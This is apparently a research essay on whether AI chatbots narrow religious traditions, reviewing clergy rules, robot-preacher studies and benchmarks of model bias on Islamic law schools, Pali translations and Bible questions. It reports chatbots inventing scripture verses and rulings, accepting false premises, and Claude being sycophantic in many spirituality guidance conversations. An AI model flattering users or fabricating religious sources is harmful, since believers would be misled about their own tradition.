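Religious institutions have also started to restrict AI, and Sikh bodies have probably gone furthest. In May 2025 the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee removed a video with AI-generated images of the Sikh gurus after protests, according to the OECD's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Pulls AI-Generated Sikh History Video After Religious Outcry* (2025). That December, five senior clergy met at the Akal Takht, the Sikhs' highest seat of religious authority, and banned the use of AI, animation or film to portray the gurus, their families, Sikh martyrs and sacred ceremonies. Babushahi's *No AI films on Sikh Gurus, no beach or palace Anand Karaj* (2025) reports that the order reaffirmed resolutions passed since 1934 by the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), an elected body that manages Sikh temples. The clergy had extended an existing rule to AI, much as one would expect if traditions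 absorb the technology.

The makers of KhalsaGPT, a Sikh chatbot, have ended "active work" on it. They told The Conversation, in an article that Asia Times republished, that they had become worried about wrong answers on sensitive religious matters. They also said they fully respect the SGPC, but it isn't clear how much its position influenced their decision.

Sikh authorities may struggle to enforce their rulings. In Sikh Siyasat News' *Akal Takht Directive Prohibiting Films on Sikh Guru’s and Sikh Shaheed’s*, the Sikh critic Malkeet Singh Bhawanigarh called the December order right but late, and said the SGPC itself was showing *Chaar Sahibzade*, an animated film about a guru's sons, in villages. Moudgil (2025), in *SGPC Raises Objection To AI-Generated Misinformation On Sikhism*, reported that the SGPC has also objected to AI misinformation about Sikh scripture. Yet an article in The Tribune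 describes Sikh-branded chatbots that carry the usual disclaimers while inventing verses and presenting them as scripture.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints accepts some uses of AI and not others. Deseret News (2025) reports that Gerrit Gong, one of its apostles, asked speakers at the church's general conference not to use AI for first drafts or final versions of their messages. The church also won't clone its leaders' voices or use AI images of God or Jesus. The church's *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises ordinary members that AI can't replace the individual work and spiritual guidance that go into a talk or a prayer, but can help with research, editing and translation. Church News (2025) reports that the online handbook has had an AI search assistant since March 2025.

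The researchers Matthew Miles and Peter Cardon sorted Latter-day Saints in a survey into three groups by their attitude to AI. In each group, between 48 and 80 percent thought AI appropriate for preparing a talk or lesson. Their answers may be consistent with the handbook, since preparation could mean the research it allows.

In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV invited, but did not order, the priests of Rome to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence". In *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026), he explained that the brain, like muscles, weakens without exercise. He added that a true homily shares the faith, which AI can never do, and that parishioners want to see their priest's own experience of Christ. There are no figures on how many priests took his advice. Among 442 Protestant pastors in a survey reported by Christianity Daily, more than 41 percent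 use AI in Bible study or sermon preparation.

These institutions responded within about three years of ChatGPT's release, which is fast by religious standards. But their rules mostly cover what clergy, speakers and filmmakers produce. None stops a believer from privately asking a chatbot what the tradition teaches, which is where narrowing would mainly happen. Such rules also need a central body to issue them, which Sunni law and halakhah lack. Where such a body exists, its limits on AI may favor the official account. For example, the Akal Takht's order requires the SGPC's prior approval for any film on Sikh history, including films by Sikhs who dispute the SGPC's account.

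### Robot preachers

If people trust machines less than clergy, traditions have some protection even without rules. Jackson, Yam and colleagues tested this in three studies, published as *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023).

The researchers began at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons. They paid visitors 1,000 yen (about $8) to fill in a survey as they left, and let them donate any of it to the temple. Of those who had heard Mindar, 68 percent donated, compared with 80 percent of those who had heard a human preacher. The two sermons were different, and Mindar's audience was less likely to believe in God to begin with, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for beliefs and earlier donations.

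At a Taoist temple in Singapore, a robot preached on some days and a human on others, using the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot gave about 27 percent less, and fewer of them agreed to hand out flyers for the temple. The robot's days were chosen at random, but the study lasted only two weeks and the analysis seems to treat every visitor as independent, so a couple of unusual days could have had a large effect on the results.

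In the third study, 274 people, mostly Christians, read a sermon online that one of the researchers had written. Some believed that a preacher had written it, and others that an AI program had. The second group expected to feel less committed to their faith if they heard it in church, averaging 5.4 out of 10 compared with 6.4 for the first group.

Jackson and colleagues argue that preachers persuade partly through costly acts, such as fasting or celibacy, which show that they believe what they teach, whereas a robot gives up nothing. This supports the idea that authority depends on more than information, but the Singapore study also raises a problem for the absorption view. Visitors also thought less of the temple when it used a robot, so a tradition that adopts AI too eagerly could lose some of its members' commitment.

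The protection also depends on people knowing when an answer comes from a machine. *God says we are right!* (2026) summarizes a study by Alam and colleagues in which Muslims said they distrusted AI for religious guidance and preferred scholars' answers. But when they rated answers without knowing the source, they preferred the AI's. They were also poor at spotting serious flaws in those answers. If an imam pasted a chatbot's answer into an email, his congregation would no longer have the clue that had made them cautious.

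*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) looked at automation in general, comparing 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. After adjustment for wealth and other technology, religiosity fell by about 3 percent per decade in countries with many industrial robots and hardly changed in those with few. The researchers argue that people turn to religion less when technology seems able to solve their practical problems. The finding is a correlation, and industrial robots don't answer questions about scripture, so it is weak evidence about the effects of chatbots.

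More recent evidence goes against the idea that believers avoid AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two samples and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

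Most of the link came from a general habit of asking for advice. Religious people also consulted more of the 13 other sources on the list, none of which were AI or explicitly religious. In the second sample, the link was stronger among people who had easy access to such sources, so chatbots were not simply filling a gap for people with nobody to ask.

This fits the absorption view fairly well, since a chatbot that is one adviser among many may do less harm than one that replaces the others. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the chatbot will later replace them. The two samples also included only eight Muslims and eight Jews.

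### Schools that died out

The four main Sunni schools have survived conquest, colonial rule and print. This is weak evidence that they will survive AI, because only schools that still exist can be cited as examples.

Several other schools died out. Al-Awza'i, who died in 774, founded a school that once prevailed in Syria and spread to Muslim Spain, where the Malikis replaced it. The school of al-Tabari, the historian and Qur'an commentator who died in 923, faded within a few generations. Al-Shafi'i reportedly said that al-Layth ibn Sa'd of Egypt was a better jurist than Malik, but that his students had let him down.

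Past survival can be a misleading guide to future survival. Suppose 16 schools go through two upheavals, with an even chance of surviving each. About four will survive both, yet each of those still has only an even chance of surviving a third. Suppose instead that half of the 16 are sturdy, with a 90 percent chance of surviving each upheaval, and half are fragile, with a 10 percent chance. Six or seven will probably survive both, almost all of them sturdy, and their average chance of surviving a third is about 89 percent.

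A school's past survival is therefore good evidence that it will survive AI only if schools differ in sturdiness and AI tests the same strengths as earlier upheavals did. Some traditions did regain variety after codification and print. But the lost Sunni schools seem to have died mainly because they lacked students and official posts rather than books. If AI reduces the number of people who train under a teacher, it could threaten a school in much the same way.

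Al-Tabari's work shows that a written record may do little to keep a school of law alive. Part of his book on the disagreements of jurists survives, including opinions of al-Awza'i. A chatbot can look them up, but no mufti today rules as a follower of al-Awza'i. Al-Tabari left Ahmad ibn Hanbal out of the book because he considered him a scholar of reports about the Prophet rather than a jurist. This infuriated Ahmad's followers, whose school still exists a thousand years after al-Tabari's died out.

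### When only the institution survives

Sunni Islam flourished while these schools disappeared, and rabbinic Judaism has a similar history. Its two main schools in the first century were the House of Hillel and the House of Shammai. According to the Talmud, a heavenly voice declared the teachings of both to be "the words of the living God" but said that the law follows Hillel. The Mishnah preserves hundreds of opinions from the House of Shammai, yet no community lives by them.

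The pressure on a minority can be direct. In the Mishnah, Rabbi Tarfon recalls lying down on a journey to recite the evening *Shema*, a daily declaration of faith, as Shammai's school required. This put him in danger from bandits. His colleagues told him he would have deserved to die for going against Hillel's school.

The safeguards cited in the arguments for resilience therefore protect different things. Rules about sermons and images protect an institution's authority, and ritual keeps people coming. A record of dissent preserves the wording of a minority reading but can't ensure that anyone lives by it. As AI spreads, a tradition could keep its members, clergy and income and still lose the last jurists willing to defend a position like Ahmad's second view on the absent funeral prayer.

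## Which readings the models actually give

If the narrowing view is right, models will mostly give the majority reading, because training and tuning tend to amplify whatever is common. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence on this. Three test models with questions about Islamic law, one compares AI translations of Buddhist scripture with human ones, and one looks at Bible chatbots. Companies have since released stronger models than those tested, so the general pattern matters more than the school whose readings each model gives most often.

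### Four correct answers

Suppose a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. Hanafis hold that the marriage is valid and that the guardian may only object to it. Malikis, Shafi'is and Hanbalis hold that it is invalid. *IslamicMMLU* includes 800 questions like this, each with four options that give the four Sunni schools' rulings without naming the schools. The model is asked, in Arabic, for the correct answer, although each option is correct according to one of the schools. A model with no preference would choose each school's ruling about a quarter of the time.

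Of the 26 models, Gemini 3 Flash divided its choices almost equally among the schools. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6 percent of the time, and several models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi one 32 to 33 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the Arabic models may have learned from Gulf sources, where they say Hanafi law predominates. That explanation is doubtful, since Saudi Arabia is mainly Hanbali and Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates are mainly Maliki.

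The reported statistics are also inconsistent with each other. The researchers use a chi-squared test, which measures how far a set of counts is from an equal split. The statistic is calculated by squaring the difference between each school's actual and expected number of choices, dividing by the expected number, and adding the four results. With 800 questions, the expected number is 200. GPT-5.1's share would be 285 Hanbali choices, which contributes 85²/200, or about 36. The other three schools must then fall short by a combined 85 choices, which adds at least 12 more and brings the total to at least 48.

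Yet the paper reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 still showed a significant preference after a correction for testing 26 models, with a chi-squared of 16.06. The corrected threshold is about 14.9, so GPT-5.1 should also have passed it easily, as should the Arabic models, whose chi-squared would be at least 21.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted far fewer than 800 questions. Their scores on ordinary fiqh questions support this. The paper describes 780 questions that compare schools, but nearly all the scores on them are multiples of 1/35, such as 77.1, 80.0 and 82.9 percent. Working backward from the other scores in the same way gives about 795 fiqh questions in total, a quarter of the 3,200 that the paper describes. If the researchers also used a quarter of the 800 questions on school preference, GPT-5.1's chi-squared could be as low as 12. That would exceed the usual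 significance threshold of 7.8 but would not be significant after the correction, as they report.

This is an inference from the published numbers. With only 200 questions, the Arabic models' apparent preference for Hanafi rulings could easily be chance. The preferences of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are better supported, though the shares would be uncertain by several percentage points.

### What an even split can hide

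A model that chose each school a quarter of the time could still narrow the tradition. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so a model gives the same answer every time it gets the same question. Gemini 3 Flash might give everyone the Hanafi ruling on guardians and the Shafi'i ruling on some point about fasting. Its choices would balance out over hundreds of questions, but everyone who asked about guardians would get the same reading.

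Those people would also be following a mixture of schools without knowing it. A Maliki who took all his rulings from such a model would get his own school's answer about one time in four. Jurists call combining the rulings of different schools *talfiq*, and many restrict it.

Counting rulings also gives a different result from counting schools. On the question about guardians, three of the four schools hold that the marriage is invalid, and only the Hanafis disagree. If a model's answers to many questions like this one were spread evenly over the schools, three quarters of them would give the majority ruling. Measured by squared shares, the effective number of schools would be 4, but the effective number of rulings would be only 1.6. A model that favored the Hanbalis would give the majority ruling more than three quarters of the time, and one that favored the Hanafis would give it less often.

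An even split doesn't show that a model knows the schools, since one that picked letters at random would also look balanced. The multiple-choice format also differs from ordinary chatbot use, where people don't normally see four options, and it prevents a model from explaining that scholars disagree.

All the questions come from one work, Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, which gives little space to minority opinions within a school. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo checked 213 of the fiqh questions and approved 207, so most of the rulings are probably right. But the test probably wouldn't show whether models mention opinions such as Ahmad ibn Hanbal's second view on the absent funeral prayer.

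### Hanafi and Maliki questions

Atif and colleagues built FiqhQA, a test set of 120 questions, mostly about worship. They ask models for each school's ruling in both English and Arabic, naming the school every time. Models answer in their own words, and a grader marks each answer fully correct, partly correct or wrong.

In English, GPT-4o did best on Hanafi questions and worst on Maliki ones. Its answers were completely wrong on 10 percent of the Hanafi questions and 23 percent of the Maliki ones. *IslamicMMLU* also has four-option multiple-choice questions that name a school, and GPT-4o's Hanafi advantage disappears on those.

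| School | FiqhQA in English, fully correct | FiqhQA in Arabic, fully correct | *IslamicMMLU*, in Arabic, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 56% | 30% | 75.9% |
| Hanbali | 49% | 28% | 83.7% |
| Shafi'i | 41% | 29% | 78.3% |
| Maliki | 37% | 26% | 76.9% |

Switching to multiple choice can narrow the gap between schools even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model knows the answers to 56 percent of Hanafi questions and 37 percent of Maliki ones. If each question has four options and the model guesses when it doesn't know, it will get about a quarter of its guesses right. It would then score about 67 percent on Hanafi questions and 53 percent on Maliki ones, so the gap would shrink from 19 points to 14.

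Seeing the options also helps a model with partial knowledge of the answer. An open question about the Maliki position on some act requires the model to produce the ruling. If a multiple-choice question uses other schools' rulings as the wrong options, a model that recognizes those can reach the Maliki ruling by elimination. This helps most with the schools a model has learned least well.

The grading method can also affect a model's score. In FiqhQA, the reference answer on the absent funeral prayer includes the Maliki explanation that the Negus was a special case. A model that answered only that the prayer isn't prescribed might get partial credit there, but it would get full credit on a multiple-choice test.

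But format probably isn't the main reason the gap disappeared. *IslamicMMLU* is entirely in Arabic, and in Arabic GPT-4o's Hanafi advantage on FiqhQA was only 4 points, which could be chance with 120 questions per school. The two tests also draw on different encyclopedias. To separate the effects, someone would have to ask the same model the same questions in both formats and both languages.

Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o learned from more Hanafi text, since websites such as IslamQA.org have a lot of it. Or the reference answers may have been better for that school, because the researchers knew Hanafi law best and corrected several entries. But the Arabic reference answers came from the same work, and the gap in Arabic is small, so the large supply of Hanafi writing in English is the more likely explanation.

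The paper also says that the disparity does not appear in Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its own figures show that it does. In English, the model was fully correct on 50 percent of Hanafi questions and 34 percent of Maliki ones. Fanar is an exception, scoring 42 percent on Shafi'i questions and 35 percent for each of the other schools.

GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers for this test from an Arabic encyclopedia, and people then checked them. It also graded every model's responses, including its own. Human graders agreed with its grades fairly well on a sample, though less well in Arabic. If GPT-4o favored its own wording, that might have raised its overall score, but it would not explain why it did so much better on one school than another.

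On average, GPT-4o's fully correct answers fell from 46 percent in English to 28 percent in Arabic, but its wrong answers rose only from 17 to 19 percent. Most of the difference was in answers that the grader called partly correct.

### Who disagreed with whom

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond the four main Sunni schools to include two Shia schools, the Twelvers and the Zaydis, and the Zahiris, a literalist Sunni school that largely died out. An expert in Islamic law drew the questions from 38 legal works written over about 1,200 years. The finished test has 718 questions in 13 kinds of task, from naming a book's author to explaining the reason behind a rule.

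The best of nine models, GPT-5, scored 67.65 percent when the prompt included worked examples. This figure is the average of its scores on 13 tasks, with each task weighted equally. One task has 267 questions, while the task of comparing positions across schools has five. GPT-5 answered one of those five correctly without examples and three with them. Those two extra answers raised its overall score by about 3 points, more than its total reported gain from the examples. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 77 percent.

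That isn't necessarily a better measure, because the largest task is too easy. Its questions are mostly about whether a given book discusses a given concept, and a model could probably do well by always answering yes. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got 98 percent of these questions right, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.

The task most relevant to minority readings has 83 questions about whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion on a point and, if so, whose. GPT-5 scored highest, at 47 percent. Models could often explain a rule, but they were much less reliable about who had disputed it. They might send someone following up a dissenting opinion to the wrong jurist.

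Models also struggled to list the exact conditions that a particular book sets for a contract, though the grading may have been too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost credit for adding two conditions to Abu Hanifa's list for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. It added that the goods must be available and that the parties must specify the place of delivery. Hanafi manuals discuss both conditions, so the model may have reported the school's position reasonably well.

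Another part of the study tested whether models would correct a mistake in the question. Some of these 51 questions assign a book to the wrong school. One describes *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, a famous Hanafi work, as Maliki and asks what is distinctively Maliki about its organization. A model that doesn't correct this will present Hanafi methods as Maliki ones, and a student who had made the same mistake would become more confident in it.

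Elmahjub and colleagues write in their abstract that six of the nine models accepted more than 40 percent of these false premises, but their detailed results show five, and only four when the prompt had no examples. The models differed greatly.

| Model, with examples in the prompt | False premises accepted, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 9 |
| Grok-4 | 13 |
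| Llama 4 Maverick | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44 |

Models with higher overall scores also tended to catch more of the mistakes. Part of this correlation arises because the false-premise questions count toward the overall score.

The study by Elmahjub and colleagues gives good reason to doubt models' knowledge of particular books. But they present their results by task rather than by school, so the study can't show whether models know Hanafi law better than Zaydi law, or which school they favor when the user doesn't name one.

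### Bodhi, Sujato and Thanissaro

In Buddhism, a disputed reading can depend on a single word. The Pali word *bhikkhu* refers to an ordained follower of the Buddha. Bhikkhu Bodhi, an American monk and scholar, leaves it untranslated. Thanissaro Bhikkhu translates it as "monk", while Bhikkhu Sujato uses "mendicant", which avoids associations with other religions.

In *PaliBench*, Metzger and Phophichit (2026) had ten models translate 1,700 passages from the Pali Canon, the scripture of Theravada Buddhism, and compared the results with three translators' versions. They used a program to turn each translation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with identical texts scoring 1.

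Eight of the ten models were closest to Bodhi on 63 to 74 percent of passages. Gemini 3 Pro was closest to Bodhi on 45 percent and to Sujato on 42 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 was closest to Sujato on 49 percent and to Bodhi on 39 percent. Metzger and Phophichit warn of "interpretive flattening". Only a fraction of the Canon's more than 10,000 discourses have several English translations, and people who read the rest through AI might get a single interpretation where human translators would have disagreed.

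Bodhi's translations are the most central of the three, since they resemble both Thanissaro's (0.89) and Sujato's (0.88) more than those two resemble each other (0.86). The results therefore don't show that the eight models learned mainly from him. Suppose the translators are points on a line, with Sujato at 0, Bodhi at 6 and Thanissaro at 10. A model that had memorized Bodhi's versions would land at 6. A model that blended all three equally would land at about 5.3, and Bodhi would still be the nearest translator. He would also be the nearest to a model trained on none of them that used standard dictionary meanings, if these happened to fall near the middle.

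Metzger and Phophichit think the pull of the center is probably not the whole explanation, but they did not test for memorization. All three translations are free online, so any of the models could have trained on them. To test for this, one could check a model's output for long runs of Bodhi's exact wording, or use discourses he translated only after the model's training cutoff.

The exceptions are more informative. Sujato is the furthest of the three from the center, so blending would not bring a model close to him. Claude Opus 4.5 more likely learned from his translations or from other similarly modern writing. Sujato has given up copyright in his work and published it in files that computers can easily process, while Bodhi's license forbids commercial use and adaptations. A translator's influence on a model may depend partly on how easy his work is to collect.

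The method may also miss some of the differences that matter most. Metzger and Phophichit note that their program gives "monks" and "mendicants" nearly identical numbers. This helps with grading because it doesn't penalize a model for choosing another valid word. But they argue that Sujato's choice of "mendicant" is an interpretation, not just a matter of style. A model could write "monk" every time and still score as closest to Sujato. Counting how often each model renders *dukkha* as "suffering", "stress" or "unsatisfactoriness" would test more directly whether readings are being lost.

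### Six questions about the Bible

For Christianity, the evidence is a small pilot study that the Bible Society supported. *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias* (Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues, 2026) looks at how chatbots answer questions on which churches differ. According to Church Times' *Bible society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* (2026), three of the six questions were about biblical themes and three about particular passages. Rees Green's *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society* gives examples, including questions about equality between men and women and about what Exodus 3–4 means "in my context". The researchers disguised their location so that the chatbots would treat them as users in other countries.

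The researchers almost certainly tested four Bible apps plus ChatGPT. Christian Today lists all five: Bible GPT, Cross Talk, Biblia Chat, Bible Chat and ChatGPT. The study's published summary and Rees Green both refer to four apps, but the summary specifies Bible apps, which ChatGPT is not, and Rees Green also describes ChatGPT's answers.

Researchers found that the chatbots had a "clear leaning towards evangelical theologies" and tended to be conservative on sexuality. Christian Today reports that the answers often treated one approach to the Bible as definitive and rarely mentioned sacramental readings or those based on church tradition. A Catholic or Orthodox user could easily miss that their own church reads a passage differently.

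Rees Green reports, however, that Bible GPT was trained on non-denominational evangelical Bible studies and Bible Chat in a Romanian tradition, and that this training strongly influenced their answers. An evangelical answer from an app built on evangelical material reflects the developer's choice and is weak evidence of how language models answer by default.

ChatGPT is the better test of that, and its pious answers surprised the researchers. Some began "Ah, the Bible!", and it offered to talk users through difficult passages with compassion. By contrast, Axios reported that models seldom mention religion when answering everyday questions about grief or family. The wording of a question may determine whether ChatGPT responds in religious or therapeutic language.

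Six questions are too few to measure how strong the evangelical tendency is, or to rank the chatbots. The researchers called the study a pilot. They held a workshop in January 2026 partly to get ideas for further research, according to the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology's *AI, Bible Apps and Hermeneutics*. The study is still useful as a warning, because some of these apps are very popular. The Bible Society's Toby Beresford told Church Times that 25 million people use Bible Chat.

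### Toward the majority?

The tests offer some support for the idea that models favor some legitimate readings over others, but not consistently those of the majority. By most estimates, the Hanafi school has the most followers of the four Sunni schools and the Hanbali school the fewest. GPT-4o's better performance on Hanafi law in English fits the narrowing view, but GPT-5.1's tendency to favor Hanbali rulings does not. Evangelicals are a minority of the world's Christians, about half of whom are Catholic, but they publish a great deal in English. Bodhi's translations are central among three English versions, but this is little evidence of how most Theravada Buddhists, who live in Asia, understand their scripture.

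These cases better fit the idea that models tend to give readings that are well documented in the language of the question. If so, AI could spread a minority reading in one place and a majority reading in another.

Some evidence also suggests that better models have weaker preferences. In *IslamicMMLU*, more accurate models tended to divide their choices more evenly among the schools. The correlation was −0.38, so accuracy accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had clear preferences, were among the eight most accurate of the 26 models. In the Pali test, the two models that did not mostly follow Bodhi ranked first and third out of ten for overall quality.

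A model that is balanced in one tradition may not be in another. Claude Opus 4.5 had the most clearly established preference among the Sunni schools but was one of the two exceptions in the Pali test. Gemini 3 Flash divided its choices among the schools almost evenly, yet it was closest to Bodhi on 69 percent of the Pali passages. A developer who found that a model treated the four Sunni schools fairly would still have to check how it handled Buddhist translators or Christian churches.

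## Whether people adopt the readings that AI gives them

A model that favors the best-documented reading won't change a tradition unless people ask it, believe the answer and act on it. Suppose half the members of a school ask a chatbot about a point of law, and it gives 80 percent of them a rival school's reading. If a quarter of those given the rival reading believe it, and half of the believers act on it, 5 percent of all members change what they do, although 40 percent received the rival reading.

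Nobody knows these shares for any real tradition. No study has yet shown that AI changed the readings that members of a religious tradition hold. Researchers have rough figures for how many people ask AI, and some experiments have tested whether people follow its advice. The nearest evidence on lasting effects comes from studies of Irish judges, Indian writers and natural scientists.

### How many people ask

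CEFE-AI, the group of universities behind the AllFaith study, estimates that religious queries make up about 5 percent of a public data set of millions of chatbot conversations. It isn't clear which data set this is. Wingate and colleagues took many of the AllFaith questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but the version they used contains only 837,989 conversations. The 5 percent presumably also includes questions from people with no stake in the answer, such as a student writing an essay on the Reformation.

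A stricter definition gives a much smaller number. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier to find conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. These made up about 6 percent of some 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Spirituality was one of nine topics and ranked below the fourth most common, personal finance, which accounted for 11 percent of the guidance conversations. Spirituality therefore made up less than 0.7 percent of all conversations.

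That figure undercounts the people who might follow a model's reading, because Anthropic left out requests for objective information. Someone who asks about the absent funeral prayer, for example, is asking for information but may well act on the answer.

Developers of religious chatbots report large audiences. The head of Longbeard says that Magisterium AI has millions of users in 190 countries. Neither that figure nor the 25 million reported for Bible Chat shows how many people came back after trying the app once. In *Ansari*, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) give more useful figures for their Islamic chatbot, which handled over 140,000 conversations between June 2023 and March 2026. They report an average of roughly 290 a day, but the total works out to about 140 a day over the whole period, so the higher figure probably describes recent months.

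General chatbots almost certainly receive far more religious questions than Ansari, which handles about 2,000 conversations a week. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined weekly users of five large AI providers at more than 1.5 billion, a total that probably counts some people more than once. If one in a hundred of those users asked one religious question a week, that would be 15 million questions.

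Surveys of believers have had mixed results. Christianity Today's *AI Preachers and Teachers?* (2024) describes an American Bible Society survey of about 2,500 people, in which 68 percent did not think AI could help with their spiritual practices. People who were less involved in a religious community were more optimistic. Yet in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, Americans who were more religious asked chatbots for moral advice more often.

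Both results could be right. People gave their opinions about AI in the first survey, which is more than two years old, and reported what they do in the second. A churchgoer can doubt that a chatbot will help her pray and still ask it whether to forgive her brother. Both surveys covered Americans, and comparable figures for Muslims, Jews, Hindus and Buddhists are hard to find.

### Asking and deferring

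People can ask a chatbot about a tradition without deferring to its answer. They may want a reminder of something they once learned, a list of passages to look up, or an opinion to argue with. But many Ansari users seem to want more than that. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, questions about practice were about as important as questions about understanding Islam. People asked, for instance, what to do about anesthesia while fasting, or whether they could eat from a shared platter. They probably meant to act on the answers, though the records don't show whether they did.

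What people already know limits what they will believe. According to Kadous and colleagues, ChatGPT was telling users as late as mid-2025 that washing the knees was a preferred step in the ablution before prayer, which no school teaches. A Muslim who has washed for prayer five times a day since childhood would notice the mistake, but a convert might not. It is unknown whether anyone followed this advice. Richter reports a similar case, in which a chatbot playing the Buddha claimed that there were five noble truths instead of four. It is harder to notice when a chatbot gives a ruling from a different school than the user's own, because that ruling is genuine and has sources to support it.

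Some experiments have tested whether people follow AI advice in general. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites Landes and colleagues, who varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. Religious chatbots usually justify their answers. About 65 percent of Ansari's answers cite primary sources. These citations let users check a ruling, but they may also persuade users who never check.

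People's reports of their behavior can differ from their actual behavior. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured both trust and behavior. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisers.

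Participants rated the AI adviser about 0.9 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human ones, and rated its advice more convincing. But the amounts they donated didn't differ significantly.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed what the participant was inclined to do | 87% | 47% |
| Suggested an amount to donate | 64% | 33% |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 |
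| Participants' average final donation | £25.80 | £28.30 |

People who got no advice donated £30.40 on average. The study was too small to rule out an effect from AI advice. Based on the published figures, AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

The experiment also doesn't show that people ignore a model that pushes them, because the model in this study hardly pushed anyone. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 trials, but in conversation it suggested donations about as large as those the human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that it had adapted to the people it was talking to.

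This matters for the tests of which school's readings models prefer, because those tests use isolated questions. A preference found that way may weaken or disappear once a user mentions what his family has always done. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Its classifier found that Claude was sycophantic, or too quick to agree, in 38 percent of guidance conversations about spirituality, compared with 9 percent of guidance conversations overall. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* examined online discussions in which participants complained that AI reinforces what people already prefer.

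A Hanafi who brings the Hanafi view to a model and is told he is right has not adopted anything new. Such sycophancy would slow narrowing, though it could also make people less willing to consider another school's arguments. It doesn't protect a convert who arrives without a view. People in the donation experiment knew roughly what they wanted to do with their own money, and their first inclination strongly predicted their final decision. Someone who doesn't know what the law says has no comparable inclination, so he is likely to defer more.

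The best-documented slant in AI religious advice comes from the conversion study by Israelsen and colleagues, who say the size of any influence on people's decisions is unknown. They had a simulated user tell 20 models that he felt drawn from one religion to another, covering every ordered pair of 14 religions and nonreligious positions. On average, the models favored Catholicism and the Bahá'í and Sikh religions, and disfavored the Jehovah's Witnesses and atheism. None of the models openly urged anyone to convert.

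Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of religion while the others tended to encourage it, so some of their influence might cancel out across a population. The cancellation would be limited if most people use the same model, and ChatGPT has about 77 percent of the market, according to the paper. An effect would also be hard to spot in ordinary statistics, because about 35 percent of American adults have already left the religion they grew up in, mostly for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

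### Irish judges and Wikipedia

The best causal evidence that a convenient online source can influence a tradition's own experts comes from a study of Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions. In early 2019, only nine of the court's decisions had articles. For *Trial by Internet* (2022), Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues had articles written, mostly by law students, about 154 more. They matched these decisions in pairs by year, area of law and earlier citations, then published one randomly chosen article from each pair and held back the other.

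Publishing a Wikipedia article about a case raised its citations by 0.064 a month, or 39 percent of the average before the experiment. A case that judges had cited about twice a year was now cited nearly three times. The increase came almost entirely from the High Court, which hears cases first, and there was no clear effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. According to MIT News' *Study finds Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*, the researchers suspect that judges and clerks with heavier workloads rely on Wikipedia more.

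The wording of judgments that cited a case also became more similar to the case's Wikipedia article once the article was online, even when the researchers left the article's quotations from the case out of the comparison. Judges or their clerks therefore seem to have picked up some of the students' own description of the law.

Whether judges' chambers read Wikipedia themselves is less certain. Thompson and colleagues reason that if only the lawyers had used it, judges would have had to respond to extra cases raised by both sides, so favorable citations (those that followed a case) and negative ones (those that rejected or distinguished it) would both have risen. Only the favorable ones clearly did. They say this conclusively rules out an equal effect on the two kinds, but the test has a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Negative citations were also only 2 percent of the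 total, too few to say much about.

The result would carry over to religious law only if busy muftis and rabbis used chatbots much as High Court judges used Wikipedia. This is plausible, since imams and teachers are already among Ansari's heaviest users, mostly for drafting sermons and lessons. The study found no effect in the higher courts, which can correct a High Court judge on appeal, but that is less reassuring for Sunni law and halakhah, which have no such hierarchy.

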